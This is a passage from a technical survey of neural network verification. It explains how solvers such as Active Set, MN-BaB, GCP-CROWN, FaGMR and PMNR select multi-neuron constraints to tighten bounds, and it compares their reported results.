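2. Find the point t\* that maximises the current Lagrangian. For each neuron, use the closed-form rule to find the multi-input constraint that t\* violates most, and add its multiplier with the value zero.
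3. Take a fixed number of gradient steps on all the multipliers in the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the planned number of steps is complete, then return the bound.

In the main experiments, Active Set took 500 steps on the triangle relaxation and then added constraints every 450 steps. Each time, it added two constraints per neuron, found at successive steps, up to seven per neuron in total. For a network with 3,172 ReLUs, this limit allows about 22,000 added constraints. The algorithm has no procedure for removing them.

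The constraints also take up memory, because the solver has to record which inputs belong to each constraint's subset S. A layer of 100 neurons with 2,048 inputs each needs 204,800 entries each time the solver adds one constraint per neuron. Convolutional layers are harder to handle because they apply the same few weights at every position in an image, but the subset can differ between positions. De Palma and colleagues wrote their own version of the convolution for this, which needs 16 to 64 times less memory and arithmetic than writing the layer out as a full matrix.

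### Why it chooses different constraints from the basic loop

The slope formula explains the selection in step 2. It applies to every constraint in the pool, including those whose multiplier is still fixed at zero. The larger a missing constraint's violation at t\*, the faster the bound should fall when its multiplier starts to grow. De Palma and colleagues, who maximise a lower bound, call the list of these slopes the supergradient. They prove that choosing its largest entries among the multi-input constraints gives the same result as the closed-form rule at t\*.

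The basic loop also picks violated constraints, but it tests them at an optimal solution of the restricted program. The point t\* is generally not such a solution, even when the multipliers are optimal. In the example, the best multipliers for the triangle program are 1 and 1, which leave L = 2 + u. The solver must set u to 1, but v and the three outputs have coefficients of zero and can take any values in their ranges. If it sets them all to their maximums, then v = 1, y₁ = y₂ = 2 and y₃ = 1. This makes x₂ = 0, where the triangle allows y₂ to be at most 1, so the point violates a constraint that is already in the program. Its objective value is 4, which is above the bound of 3.

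This point violates candidate A by 4 and candidate C by 2. The basic loop never adds C in this example, because no optimal solution violates it. A dual solver that added every violated candidate would add both A and C, and C's multiplier would be useless.

The example also shows why gradient solvers need so many steps. Dual simplex lowered the bound from 3 to 2 in a single exchange. A gradient step of size 0.05 from the same point raises A's multiplier to 0.2 and one of the triangle multipliers to 1.05, which worsens the bound to 3.9. The next step lowers both triangle multipliers to 0.95, A's multiplier to 0 and the bound to 3.05. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the bound approaches 2, but gradually and unevenly. Active Set uses Adam, an update rule popular for training neural networks, because it converges faster in practice.

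A solver can recover an optimal solution of the restricted program from a series of dual steps. However, De Palma and colleagues point out that it would have to run the multipliers to convergence before adding constraints each time, which would waste the method's main advantage, reaching a good bound quickly. Since t\* would not be the optimum even then, they see no theoretical reason to wait. They tried adding constraints every 300, 450 and 600 steps and found little difference, though adding them earlier tended to give better bounds in the same time.

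The quality of the selection mattered much more. When the solver added random multi-input constraints instead of the most violated ones, its bounds were only slightly better than those of the triangle relaxation. So t\* seems to be a good enough place to look for constraints, even though it is not a solution of the program. But a constraint violated at t\* does not mean that the restricted bound can still improve, so Active Set stops after a set number of steps rather than when it finds no more violations.

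### Saddle Point and capped multipliers

Each constraint that Active Set adds increases its memory use and the time per step. De Palma and colleagues designed a second solver, Saddle Point, whose memory use stays the same no matter how many constraints it uses.

Saddle Point relies on the fact that the Lagrangian depends on the multipliers only through the total coefficient that the weighted constraints give each variable, Σ λᵢaᵢ, and the total of their limits, Σ λᵢbᵢ. The solver can store these totals without keeping track of which constraints went into them.

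An ordinary gradient step would still be impossible, since it would change the multiplier of every violated constraint, and there could be 10³⁰ of them for one neuron. Saddle Point uses a Frank-Wolfe method instead. At each step it finds the most violated constraint for each neuron and considers a target in which that constraint has all of the neuron's weight. If the neuron violates nothing, the target weight is zero. The solver then moves the totals a fraction of the way to the target:

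new totals = (1 − γ) × old totals + γ × target totals

The fraction γ shrinks as the run continues, and was 1/(t + 10) at step t in the experiments. The solver measures the violations at a running average of its earlier points, and also uses γ to update that average.

The target exists only if the total weight is finite, so the solver caps the sum of the multipliers for each neuron. If a cap is too low, it rules out the best proof, and the bound cannot reach that of the full program however long the solver runs. The bound is still valid, because the capped multipliers are non-negative. A search could find caps that are high enough, but it might require several complete runs. Saddle Point bases its caps on its initial multipliers, and uses a small constant where these are zero.

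### Results against Gurobi

De Palma and colleagues first compared bounds on a normally trained CIFAR network, using 2,567 test images and nine objectives per image. Their Gurobi baseline solved the triangle program, added the most violated multi-input constraint for each neuron, and solved the program again. After 600 steps, Active Set had better bounds on average than Gurobi and had taken about a twentieth of the time. Runs of 1,050 and 1,650 steps improved the bounds much further and took a fraction of Gurobi's time.

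Part of that advantage comes from the hardware, since Active Set ran on a GPU and Gurobi on four CPU cores. But Active Set also produced better bounds in less time when it ran on a CPU. In the longer runs, Active Set could also add up to seven constraints per neuron, while Gurobi had only one because solving the program repeatedly took too long.

The gain depended on the network. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, the multi-input constraints gave a smaller improvement over the triangle relaxation, and Active Set needed about 2,500 steps to get the same relative advantage over Gurobi. Saddle Point was rarely worth using for short runs but became competitive in long ones, where it could also start from the result of a few Active Set steps.

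Better bounds speed up branch and bound only if having fewer cases saves more time than the extra work on each case adds. De Palma and colleagues tested this on three CIFAR networks, with 100 true robustness properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. The table gives the average time and the share of properties still undecided at the limit.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
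| Triangle relaxation, 180 gradient steps | 827 s (19%) | 534 s (12%) | 253 s (4%) |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 s (7%) | 170 s (3%) | 227 s (2%) |
| Gurobi, triangles then one added constraint per neuron | 949 s (15%) | 762 s (6%) | 800 s (2%) |
| Gurobi, exact encoding with added constraints | 3,228 s (82%) | 2,501 s (64%) | 3,339 s (91%) |

On the Base network, the added constraints cut the average number of cases from about 68,600 to 9,500. Branch and bound with Gurobi examined only about 1,600 cases per property, but took roughly 0.6 seconds per case, compared with 0.04 seconds for Active Set. The exact encoding, which had worked well for Anderson and colleagues on small networks, timed out on most properties here. Another verifier, ERAN, left slightly fewer properties undecided than Active Set on Base and Deep but took longer on average on all three networks.

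Taking more steps per case did not always make verification faster. De Palma and colleagues combined Active Set with the triangle solver, which handled the easier cases. Increasing Active Set's steps from 100 to 600 reduced the average time from 415 to 360 seconds on Base and from 200 to 148 on Deep, but raised it from 163 to 181 on Wide. With 1,650 steps, all three averages were higher than with 100.

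Their verifier chooses a solver for each case by estimating how many further cases each solver would create. Suppose the bound has to fall by g to prove the property, and each split lowers it by about i. The estimated tree then has g/i levels below the current case and contains 2^(g/i + 1) − 1 cases. If g is ten times i, that is 2,047 cases. If the tighter solver's initial bound is 3i lower, the tree has only 255 cases, so that solver is worth using if it takes less than eight times as long per case.

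### Multi-neuron constraints in MN-BaB

Active Set handles only multi-input constraints. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, brought PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints to the GPU with a verifier called MN-BaB. It extends DeepPoly's backward pass. At each ReLU layer, MN-BaB:

1. adds the multi-neuron constraints, weighted by their multipliers, which changes the coefficients of the layer's outputs and inputs;
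2. replaces each output by one of its single-neuron bounds, as DeepPoly does, but based on the new coefficients;
3. adds weighted constraints for any neurons that branch and bound has fixed as active or inactive.

The pass ends at the network's input with a bound that depends on all the multipliers. MN-BaB improves the multipliers with gradient steps and also adjusts the slope α of each neuron's lower bound, y ≥ αx, where α can be any value between 0 and 1.

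MN-BaB adds constraints eagerly, giving every multi-neuron constraint computed for a layer a multiplier from the start. Ferrari and colleagues describe no step that filters these constraints and do not report how many there are. A large pool is less of a problem here than in a simplex solver, because an unnecessary constraint only adds a little arithmetic to each pass. They estimate that the work for a ReLU layer is proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of multi-neuron constraints, while a fully connected layer takes one operation per weight. PRIMA's roughly 16,000 constraints on the 5×100 network come to about 3,200 per layer, compared with 10,000 weights in each matrix between two hidden layers.

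MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose which neuron to split. A constraint with a large multiplier strongly influences the bound, and splitting one of its neurons makes the description of that neuron exact. For each neuron, MN-BaB multiplies the output's coefficient in each multi-neuron constraint by that constraint's multiplier and adds up the results. It does the same for the neuron's input, then adds the absolute values of the two totals to get the neuron's score. In the three-neuron example, the final proof used only A, with a multiplier of 1/2. Written with the neuron inputs, A is 2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2. Its weighted coefficients are 1 for each output and −1/2 for each input, so the first two neurons score 1.5 and the third scores 0. The score needs no extra backward pass because the solver already has all the numbers.

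Ferrari and colleagues call this rule active constraint score branching, or ACS. They tested it on two residual networks, in which a layer's output can skip past the next few layers. Both have the same architecture, with 10,340 neurons, but ResNet6-B had stronger training for robustness. The table shows how many of the first 100 images were proved robust and the average time. BaBSR is an earlier branching rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound but does not account for multi-neuron constraints.

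| Branching rule | Multi-neuron constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| None | Yes | 39 (13.2 s) | 61 (4.1 s) |
| BaBSR | No | 42 (247.1 s) | 61 (78.3 s) |
| BaBSR | Yes | 47 (212.8 s) | 63 (65.5 s) |
| ACS | Yes | 51 (186.4 s) | 65 (52.0 s) |
| ACS, adjusted for the work per split | Yes | 55 (170.7 s) | 67 (37.8 s) |

Attacks showed that at most 75 images could be robust on ResNet6-A and at most 71 on ResNet6-B. With BaBSR, the constraints alone gave five more proofs on ResNet6-A and two more on ResNet6-B. The improved branching rules then added another eight and four, respectively. At least in these experiments, using the multipliers to guide the splits contributed about as much as using them to tighten the bound.

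Multi-neuron constraints reduced the number of cases by two to three orders of magnitude, and ACS reduced it by one to two more. Average times fell far less, largely because properties that time out under both methods dominate the averages. On small, heavily studied networks, MN-BaB had no advantage. ERAN, which by then combined PRIMA's constraints with a partly exact integer encoding, verified 73.2% of images on one small MNIST network, while MN-BaB verified at most 71.0%.

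### Arbitrary constraints in GCP-CROWN

Integer-programming solvers generate many kinds of cuts that fit neither family. A single cut can involve neurons from several layers as well as the on-off variables z. Zhang and colleagues developed GCP-CROWN so that a GPU verifier could use any of these cuts.

GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN, which uses a similar backward pass with adjustable slopes and multipliers for the splits. GCP-CROWN gives each added constraint its own multiplier. When the pass reaches a layer that appears in the constraint, it adds the constraint's coefficients, weighted by that multiplier. If the multipliers for the added constraints are all zero, the result is β-CROWN's bound.

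The usual backward pass eliminates each unstable neuron's on-off variable z by combining the neuron's two upper limits, y ≤ uz and y ≤ x − l(1 − z), into the upper side of the triangle. Here l and u are again the limits on the neuron's input. When a cut also contains z, a different combination can be better, and Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for it. The formula treats each neuron separately, so the bound may stay slightly above the optimum of the linear program even with the best multipliers.

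The cuts come from CPLEX, because Gurobi cannot export the ones it finds. The verifier disables branching in CPLEX so that CPLEX only looks for cuts, and runs it on the CPU while branch and bound proceeds on the GPU. Before each round of cases, the verifier collects any new cuts without waiting for CPLEX. It works on the easiest cases first, so that more cuts have arrived by the time it reaches the hard ones. Since CPLEX works on the original problem, without any splits, its cuts are valid in every case.

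Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts for 39 hard properties from the oval21 benchmark. The verifier used between 318 and 4,162 cuts per property, with a mean of 1,683. CPLEX generated 65,647 cuts in total, which is also about 1,683 per property, so the verifier apparently kept them all, and any selection must have happened inside CPLEX.

These cuts are very different from PRIMA's constraints. About 99.5% involve more than one layer, and all contain at least one on-off variable. Without branching, they lowered the bound by 0.51 on average, from a mean of 2.54. The improvement ranged from 0.04 to 1.54 and was enough to prove four of the 39 properties, while the other 35 still needed branch and bound.

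The effect on the whole search was much larger. The next table covers the same three networks that De Palma and colleagues used, again with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. The Active Set figures come from an earlier publication, so the hardware differs.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Set | 381.8 s (7%) | 165.9 s (3%) | 190.3 s (2%) |
| β-CROWN | 118.2 s (3%) | 78.3 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |
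| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s (0%) | 3.0 s (0%) | 3.9 s (0%) |

β-CROWN beat Active Set without any constraints beyond single neurons and splits. On Base it went through about 208,000 cases per property, compared with 12,000 for Active Set, but it processed them so fast that it still finished sooner. Adding the cuts reduced the number to about 2,600. On the Deep network, GCP-CROWN actually needed more cases than β-CROWN (111 against 41), possibly because it takes them in a different order, and it saved less than two seconds.

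On oval21, GCP-CROWN proved 23 of at most 27 robust instances, while α,β-CROWN, the verifier it builds on, proved 11 and MN-BaB proved 10. (The 23 comes from the paper's table, but the text gives 22.) An ordinary integer-programming solver with good ranges for the neurons also proved 15, so the gain may not come only from CPLEX. On seven other MNIST and CIFAR networks, GCP-CROWN proved between 1.5 and 6 percentage points more images than β-CROWN, though it took longer on some of them.

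### What current verifiers do

These solvers date from 2021 and 2022, and α,β-CROWN has changed considerably since then. The version that won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2022 included GCP-CROWN. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers run every tool on standard hardware with settings chosen by its developers, so the results are easier to compare than those of separate papers.

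GCP-CROWN's main weakness was its dependence on CPLEX. Zhou, Brix and colleagues write in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) that integer-programming solvers scale poorly, so large networks could not benefit from the solvers' cuts. Their own method, BICCOS, infers cuts from cases the verifier has already proved, and became part of the α,β-CROWN version that won in 2024.

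*Clip-and-Verify*, a later addition to α,β-CROWN, uses linear constraints that the verifier already has to shrink the input region and the neurons' ranges, without adding the constraints to a linear program or calling a linear programming solver. For example, suppose a backward pass shows that the objective is at most u + v − 1, where the inputs u and v are both between −1 and 1. The property can then fail only where u + v ≥ 1, which is impossible if either input is negative. The verifier can therefore limit both inputs to the range from 0 to 1, a quarter of the original area, and use this smaller region to compute tighter triangles for every neuron. On some problems, *Clip-and-Verify* removed 96% of the cases in branch and bound.

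## Choosing neuron groups before computing their constraints

A verifier can predict which neuron groups matter and compute constraints only for those, instead of computing every group's constraints and then searching them. This keeps the linear program small and also saves some of the work of generating constraints. How much generation time it can save depends on the network. Müller and colleagues found that PRIMA spent about half its time generating multi-neuron constraints on the 5×100 network, but only about 7% on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where the solver took longer.

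Unlike the loop, a verifier that chooses groups first is not guaranteed to reach the full bound. Its bound is still sound, but the verifier doesn't check any constraints from the groups it left out, so it cannot determine how far its bound is above the full one. Running the loop on the selected groups would not fix this, because the result would only match the bound from a program containing all of those groups' constraints.

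### Partition size, group size and overlap in PRIMA

PRIMA sorts a layer's neurons by the size of their triangles, divides them into sets, and forms groups only within each set. Three settings control the number of groups. The partition size is the number of neurons in each set, the group size k is the number of neurons in each group, and the overlap is the largest number of neurons that two groups can share.

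A layer of 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three. An overlap setting of 1 removes most of them, because no pair of neurons can appear in two groups. There are 4,950 pairs and each group uses three of them, so PRIMA can form at most 1,650 groups. Dividing the layer into sets of 20 reduces the maximum to 315. If the overlap is 2, any two groups of three are allowed, and the five sets allow 5,700 groups in total.

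Müller and colleagues tried several settings on the first 100 MNIST test images with the 5×100 network:

| Partition size | Group size | Overlap | Images proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles only | – | – | 21 | 2.6 s |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 26 | 5.8 s |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 28 | 6.5 s |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 28 | 67.8 s |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 28 | 54.1 s |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 28 | 16.6 s |

Beyond sets of 20 neurons with an overlap of 1, using more or larger groups increased the time up to tenfold without verifying any more images. The bounds may still have improved, because the number of verified images changes only when a bound crosses zero.

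For ReLU networks, PRIMA usually uses a partition size large enough to put the whole layer in one set. Sorting by triangle size then no longer puts any neurons in different sets, and the overlap rule is the main restriction left. It spreads the groups evenly over the layer, regardless of which neurons affect the property.

### How much the choice of groups matters

Müller and colleagues also measured how the grouping affects the bound, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images and a small convolutional network. They started with PRIMA's standard groups of three, with a partition size of 100 and an overlap of 1, and counted the improvement of these groups over the triangle bound as 100%. They then removed groups at random. With a tenth of the groups left, the verifier kept 37% of the improvement. The other nine-tenths added the remaining 63%, an average of about 7% per tenth.

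Completely random groups did worse than PRIMA's standard selection. With the same number of groups, the improvement was about 10 percentage points smaller, and matching PRIMA's precision took about twice as many groups. Müller and colleagues explain that some random groups overlap heavily and some neurons may not appear in any group. With a tenth as many groups, large overlaps are less likely, and the difference shrank to 3.4 percentage points.

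They conclude that PRIMA is fairly insensitive to the exact grouping as long as there are enough groups, but they compare only PRIMA's evenly spread groups with randomly chosen ones. The 37% comes from a random tenth of the standard groups, and a tenth chosen for its likely effect on the bound might keep more.

### Estimating volumes without computing hulls

The verifier FaGMR replaces PRIMA's grouping method and keeps the rest. In *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, Tang, Zheng and Liu observe that some groups are redundant because the constraints from other groups already imply theirs. Finding these groups exactly would require computing their hulls, so Tang et al. use volume instead. They assume that a group whose hull has a large volume gives a loose relaxation and is more likely to be redundant.

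FaGMR estimates the volume from quantities that are available before the hull computation. Let rᵢ be the width of neuron i's input range, mᵢ its highest possible output, and V the volume of the octahedron that limits the group's inputs. For a group of k neurons, the two estimates are

upper estimate = V × m₁ × … × mₖ

lower estimate = (r₁m₁ × … × rₖmₖ)/(2k)!

The upper estimate is a true upper bound. Every point of the hull has its inputs in the octahedron and each output between 0 and mᵢ, so the hull fits inside a prism with this volume. V can be computed in k dimensions, rather than the hull's 2k.

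In the three-neuron example, the first neuron has r = 4 and m = 2, and the third has r = 2 and m = 1. Their inputs can vary over a region of area 4, so the upper estimate for the pair is 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. The lower estimate is (4 × 2 × 2 × 1)/24, or about 0.67.

For each unstable neuron, FaGMR goes through all the possible groups that contain it and applies these rules:

1. If it has not kept any group for this neuron yet, it keeps the new one.
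2. If the new group's upper estimate is no larger than the largest lower estimate among the kept groups, it keeps only the new group.
3. If the new group's lower estimate is at least as large as the smallest upper estimate among the kept groups, it discards the new group.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the new group as well.

The final selection contains every group kept for at least one of its neurons. Each unstable neuron is therefore in at least one group if the layer has at least k unstable neurons.

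FaGMR's result can depend on the order in which it processes the groups. Suppose the lower and upper estimates are 2 and 10 for group P, 1 and 5 for Q, and 0.5 and 1.5 for R. If FaGMR processes them in this order, it first keeps P and Q, then discards both when it reaches R, because R's upper estimate is below P's lower one. In the opposite order, it keeps R and Q and discards only P. The estimates for Q and R overlap, so they don't clearly justify discarding Q.

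The lower estimate is not a lower bound on the volume for groups whose inputs are almost equal, though Tang and colleagues treat it as one. If the inputs are p and p + 0.01q, with p and q between −1 and 1, the possible input pairs form a thin diagonal strip, and the upper estimate is about 0.04. The lower estimate uses only the inputs' separate ranges and is about 0.17. Under rule 2, another group with an upper estimate of 0.1 could then replace this one, even if the other group's hull were larger.

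Volume is also an ambiguous measure, because a hull can be small for two reasons. The inputs may depend strongly on each other, in which case joint constraints help, or the neurons may simply have narrow ranges. Halving one ReLU's range divides its contribution to the lower estimate by four. But a neuron with a narrow range already has a small triangle, so a joint constraint may add little.

### FaGMR compared with PRIMA

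Tang and colleagues compared FaGMR with PRIMA's default grouping, using groups of three neurons throughout. The table gives the average number of groups and time per image, and the number of images proved robust. ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel.

| Network and ε | Groups, PRIMA | Groups, FaGMR | Time, PRIMA | Time, FaGMR | Proved, PRIMA | Proved, FaGMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100, 0.015 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 38.8 s | 33.5 s | 974 | 974 |
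| MNIST 5×100, 0.026 | 37.4 | 25.5 | 47.0 s | 40.3 s | 970 | 970 |
| MNIST 9×100, 0.026 | 338 | 139 | 61.6 s | 57.6 s | 911 | 911 |
| MNIST 6×200, 0.015 | 1,500 | 877 | 68.6 s | 57.6 s | 958 | 959 |
| MNIST ConvMed, 0.026 | 208 | 108 | 60.1 s | 54.8 s | 975 | 975 |
| MNIST ConvBig, 0.03 | 259 | 126 | 89.6 s | 96.9 s | 924 | 926 |
| CIFAR ConvSmall, 4/255 | 2,300 | 1,400 | 34.6 s | 24.2 s | 452 | 452 |
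| CIFAR ConvMed, 2/255 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 251.6 s | 223.6 s | 295 | 295 |
| CIFAR ResNet2b, 1/255 | 7,000 | 1,100 | 407.5 s | 199.4 s | 158 | 158 |

FaGMR never proved fewer images than PRIMA. Tang and colleagues report an average time saving of 11.2%. The simple average over these nine rows is about 16%, or 11.5% without ResNet2b, where FaGMR took half as long as PRIMA. On ConvBig, FaGMR was 8% slower, although it used half as many groups and did not run out of memory in two cases where PRIMA did.

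The time savings are mostly smaller than the reductions in groups because the verifier still has other work to do. On 5×100 with ε = 0.015, FaGMR cut the total time spent generating constraints from about 5,000 to 2,200 seconds, but the time spent solving linear programs only fell from 32,600 to 30,000 seconds. Grouping took 132 seconds in total, compared with less than one second for PRIMA. On the CIFAR ConvSmall network, generation time fell from 9,900 to 4,500 seconds and solving time from 5,100 to 3,200 seconds.

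Tang and colleagues also ran PRIMA with every possible group of three neurons. On the eight benchmarks where this was practical, it never verified more images than FaGMR, and it verified fewer only when it ran out of memory. The groups that FaGMR left out therefore don't seem to have been necessary for any proof. But nearly all the images were verifiable, so the experiment could not show much loss of precision, and Tang and colleagues do not report the bounds themselves.

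The proof counts also conflict with those of Müller and colleagues. The 9×100 and 6×200 networks appear to be the ones they call 8×100 and 5×200, because the numbers of neurons, the numbers of correctly classified images and the values of ε all match. Müller and colleagues found counterexamples that left at most 820 and 901 images that could be robust, but FaGMR's proof counts are 911 and 959. Unless the networks or the scaling of ε differ, these results cannot all be correct. FaGMR and PRIMA ran in the same setup, so comparing their times may still be valid, but the comparison probably applies to much easier problems than those in the PRIMA paper.

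### Borrowing a score from branching

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) leaves out many more groups. Its method, PMNR, generates joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time, all from one layer. It chooses them with a score adapted from branch and bound, where a verifier also has to find the neurons whose relaxation causes the most imprecision.

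*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original score to predict how much the output bound would improve after splitting a neuron. Computing the new bound for every possible split would take too long, so the score reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already calculated. It takes a bound on the output in terms of the neuron, inserts the tighter description of the neuron that holds in one of the split's two cases, and replaces the remaining variables with their ranges. This gives a rough estimate of the output bound in that case.

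PMNR calculates upper and lower bounds on the output this way and combines them over the cases. A neuron's score is the average width of the resulting output range. PMNR picks the layer with the largest total score and then the highest-scoring unstable neurons in it. The score measures how uncertain the output remains rather than how much a joint constraint would reduce that uncertainty.

### Building hyperplanes and tightening them by cases

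PMNR does not compute a hull for the chosen neurons. It uses constraints of the form

Σ eᵢ(yᵢ − sᵢxᵢ) ≤ d,

where each eᵢ is −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them are nonzero, and sᵢ is the slope of the neuron's upper or lower linear bound. The boundary of each constraint is a hyperplane, and only its limit d remains to be found. There are four sign patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. PMNR uses each pattern with the upper slopes and again with the lower slopes, so a pair gives eight constraints.

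To find d, PMNR first maximises the left side over the relaxed network, using a dual method. It then repeats the calculation for every combination of cases, replacing each chosen neuron's relaxation with its exact description in that case. Every true behaviour of the network belongs to one of these combinations, so the largest of the resulting upper bounds is valid for every behaviour.

The toy network shows how much this can help. The triangles' upper sides have slope 1/2, so one of the constraints is

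(y₁ − x₁/2) + (y₂ − x₂/2) ≤ d.

The triangles alone give d = 2, since each bracket is at most 1, but checking the four combinations of active and inactive neurons gives d = 1. If both neurons are active, the left side is (x₁ + x₂)/2 = p. If only the first is active, it is (x₁ − x₂)/2 = q. If only the second is active, it is −q, and if neither is active, it is −p. None of these can exceed 1, so d = 1 is enough. Multiplying the inequality by 2 and rearranging gives 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2, the joint constraint that completed the proof in the first section.

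The fixed pattern can also miss faces of the hull. In the three-neuron example, the hull for the first and third neurons includes y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ − x₃. PMNR cannot produce this constraint because it contains x₃ without y₃.

Leaving neurons out can weaken the constraints on the neurons that remain, because PMNR uses earlier constraints to tighten later ones. In one worked example, a constraint had a limit of 5 when PMNR generated constraints for almost all neurons, but 20 when it generated them for only two. Both sets of constraints were enough to prove the property.

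After generating the constraints, PMNR solves linear programs to narrow the ranges of the neurons throughout the network. It can repeat the whole process up to ten times, with a new choice of neurons each time.

### Results in Marabou

The experiments added PMNR to Marabou, a verifier that splits a problem into cases and tightens bounds as it searches them. PMNR replaced DeepPoly only for the bounds computed before any splitting. A fuller version, PMNR-ALL, generated constraints for consecutive groups of neurons in every layer, covering nearly all the unstable neurons. Another version chose a layer and its neurons at random. The table shows how many MNIST robustness questions each version settled with a limit of 235 minutes per question.

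| Network | Questions | DeepPoly | PMNR | PMNR, random neurons | PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU 5×100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU 8×100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU 14×28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLUSignMax | 36 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| ReLUBilinearSoftmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 10 | 36 |
| LeakyReLUSigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 273 | 94 |

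PMNR solved 99 more questions than DeepPoly, 65 of them on a single network. On the four networks with piecewise-linear activations, PMNR solved 245 and DeepPoly solved 174. (The paper's text gives 156 for DeepPoly, but the counts for these networks in its table add up to 174.) DeepPoly was faster on dozens of easy questions, where computing tighter bounds was unnecessary.

Joint constraints account for part of the gain. A version that narrowed the ranges with linear programs but used no joint constraints solved only 194 questions. Most of the benefit came in the first round, as one round of PMNR solved 298 questions and ten rounds solved 301.

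The branching score made a difference on only two of the six networks. On the other four, random selection solved the same number of questions, including the 65 extra ones on LeakyReLU 8×100. This fits the finding that PRIMA is not very sensitive to its grouping. On ReLUSignMax, however, random selection solved half as many questions as DeepPoly did without joint constraints, so adding joint constraints on poorly chosen neurons can give worse results than adding none.

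On ReLUBilinearSoftmax, selecting neuron groups reduced precision. PMNR solved 29 of the 36 questions, while PMNR-ALL solved all of them. The extra constraints made PMNR-ALL much slower, averaging 6,485 seconds per solved question compared with 54 for PMNR. On most of the other networks, PMNR-ALL ran out of time before its tighter bounds could help.

PMNR's large lead over PMNR-ALL may not carry over to PRIMA. PMNR-ALL has to run several optimisations for each constraint, whereas PRIMA computes a whole group's constraints in milliseconds. The paper leaves a comparison with PRIMA and kPoly to future work. It also tests only small networks, with at most 800 hidden neurons, and none uses only ReLU activations.

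### What each score knows about the objective

FaGMR's volume estimates do not depend on the objective, so they rank the groups the same way for all nine wrong classes of an MNIST image. In the three-neuron example, the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} have equal volumes, because changing the sign of v turns one into the other, so any score based only on volume ranks them equally. But for the objective y₁ − y₃, the hull of {1, 3} lowers the bound from 1.5 to the true maximum of 1, while the hull of {2, 3} leaves it at 1.5.

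Estimating the bound after a split could make the distinction. If the first neuron is active, y₁ = u + v, and since y₃ ≥ u, the objective is at most v ≤ 1. If it is inactive, the objective is at most 0. Splitting the first neuron therefore lowers the bound to 1, while splitting either of the others leaves it at 1.5. The first neuron ranks highest, and either pair that includes it gives the exact bound.

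Ignoring the objective is not always a problem. For the objective y₁ + y₂, the pair {1, 2} has an upper estimate of 32, and the other two pairs have 8 each. Only the hull of {1, 2} lowers the bound from 3 to 2 by itself, but the hulls of the other two pairs together also lower it to 2, because they contain y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ − x₃ and y₂ ≤ 1 + x₂ − x₃. The pair with the largest estimate is then unnecessary for this objective, as FaGMR assumes.

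The branching score has the opposite weakness. It estimates each neuron's effect on the output separately, without checking whether the chosen neurons' inputs depend on each other. Two neurons with inputs u and v could both score highly even if u and v vary independently, in which case a joint constraint would add nothing to the triangles. FaGMR's upper estimate partly accounts for dependence, through the volume of the octahedron. A score that combined this with an estimate of the effect on the objective might work better than either alone.

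A verifier can also use the current solution to choose groups. *Solution-Aware Vs Global ReLU Selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the related choice of which neurons to encode exactly with integer variables. Its method needed about one sixth as many integer variables as earlier methods for the same accuracy. After solving, a verifier that selects groups could use the small linear program described earlier to check its final solution against the groups it left out. If the solution lay in every omitted hull, the bound would equal the full bound. PRIMA, FaGMR and PMNR do not make this check.

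## Reusing constraints across cases and repeated bound computations

Verifying one image can require solving thousands of linear programs. Branch and bound solves at least one for each case, each wrong class is a separate objective, and many verifiers also solve programs to bound the values of internal neurons. These programs differ only in their objective or in a few constraints, so a constraint that helped in one may help in others.

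### Where a constraint is valid

Each case in branch and bound covers part of the original input region, so any constraint that holds for the whole region also holds in every case. GCP-CROWN can therefore share CPLEX's cuts among all its cases, and a verifier like MN-BaB can compute multi-neuron constraints once for the whole search. However, a constraint derived after fixing a neuron is guaranteed to hold only in the cases below that split.

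In the three-neuron example, y₁ = max(0, u + v), and the constraints y₁ ≤ 1 + u and y₁ ≤ 1 + v hold for all inputs. Now take the case in which the third neuron is active, so u lies between 0 and 1. With this narrower range, the multi-input formula also gives

y₁ ≤ u + (1 + v)/2.

At u = v = 0, this constraint limits y₁ to 1/2, while both old ones allow 1. But at u = v = −1 its right side is −1, although the true output is 0. If the verifier also used the constraint in the case u ≤ 0, it would exclude true behaviours and might prove a false property. The verifier therefore has to store each local constraint with the splits it depends on, and use it only in cases that include all of those splits.

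The same example shows how old constraints become loose. The constraint y₁ ≤ 1 + u still holds when u ≥ 0, but it is no longer the tightest available. Multi-neuron constraints can also become loose. If splits confine u and v to the range from −1/2 to 1/2, then |x₁| + |x₂| cannot exceed 1, but candidate A still allows 2.

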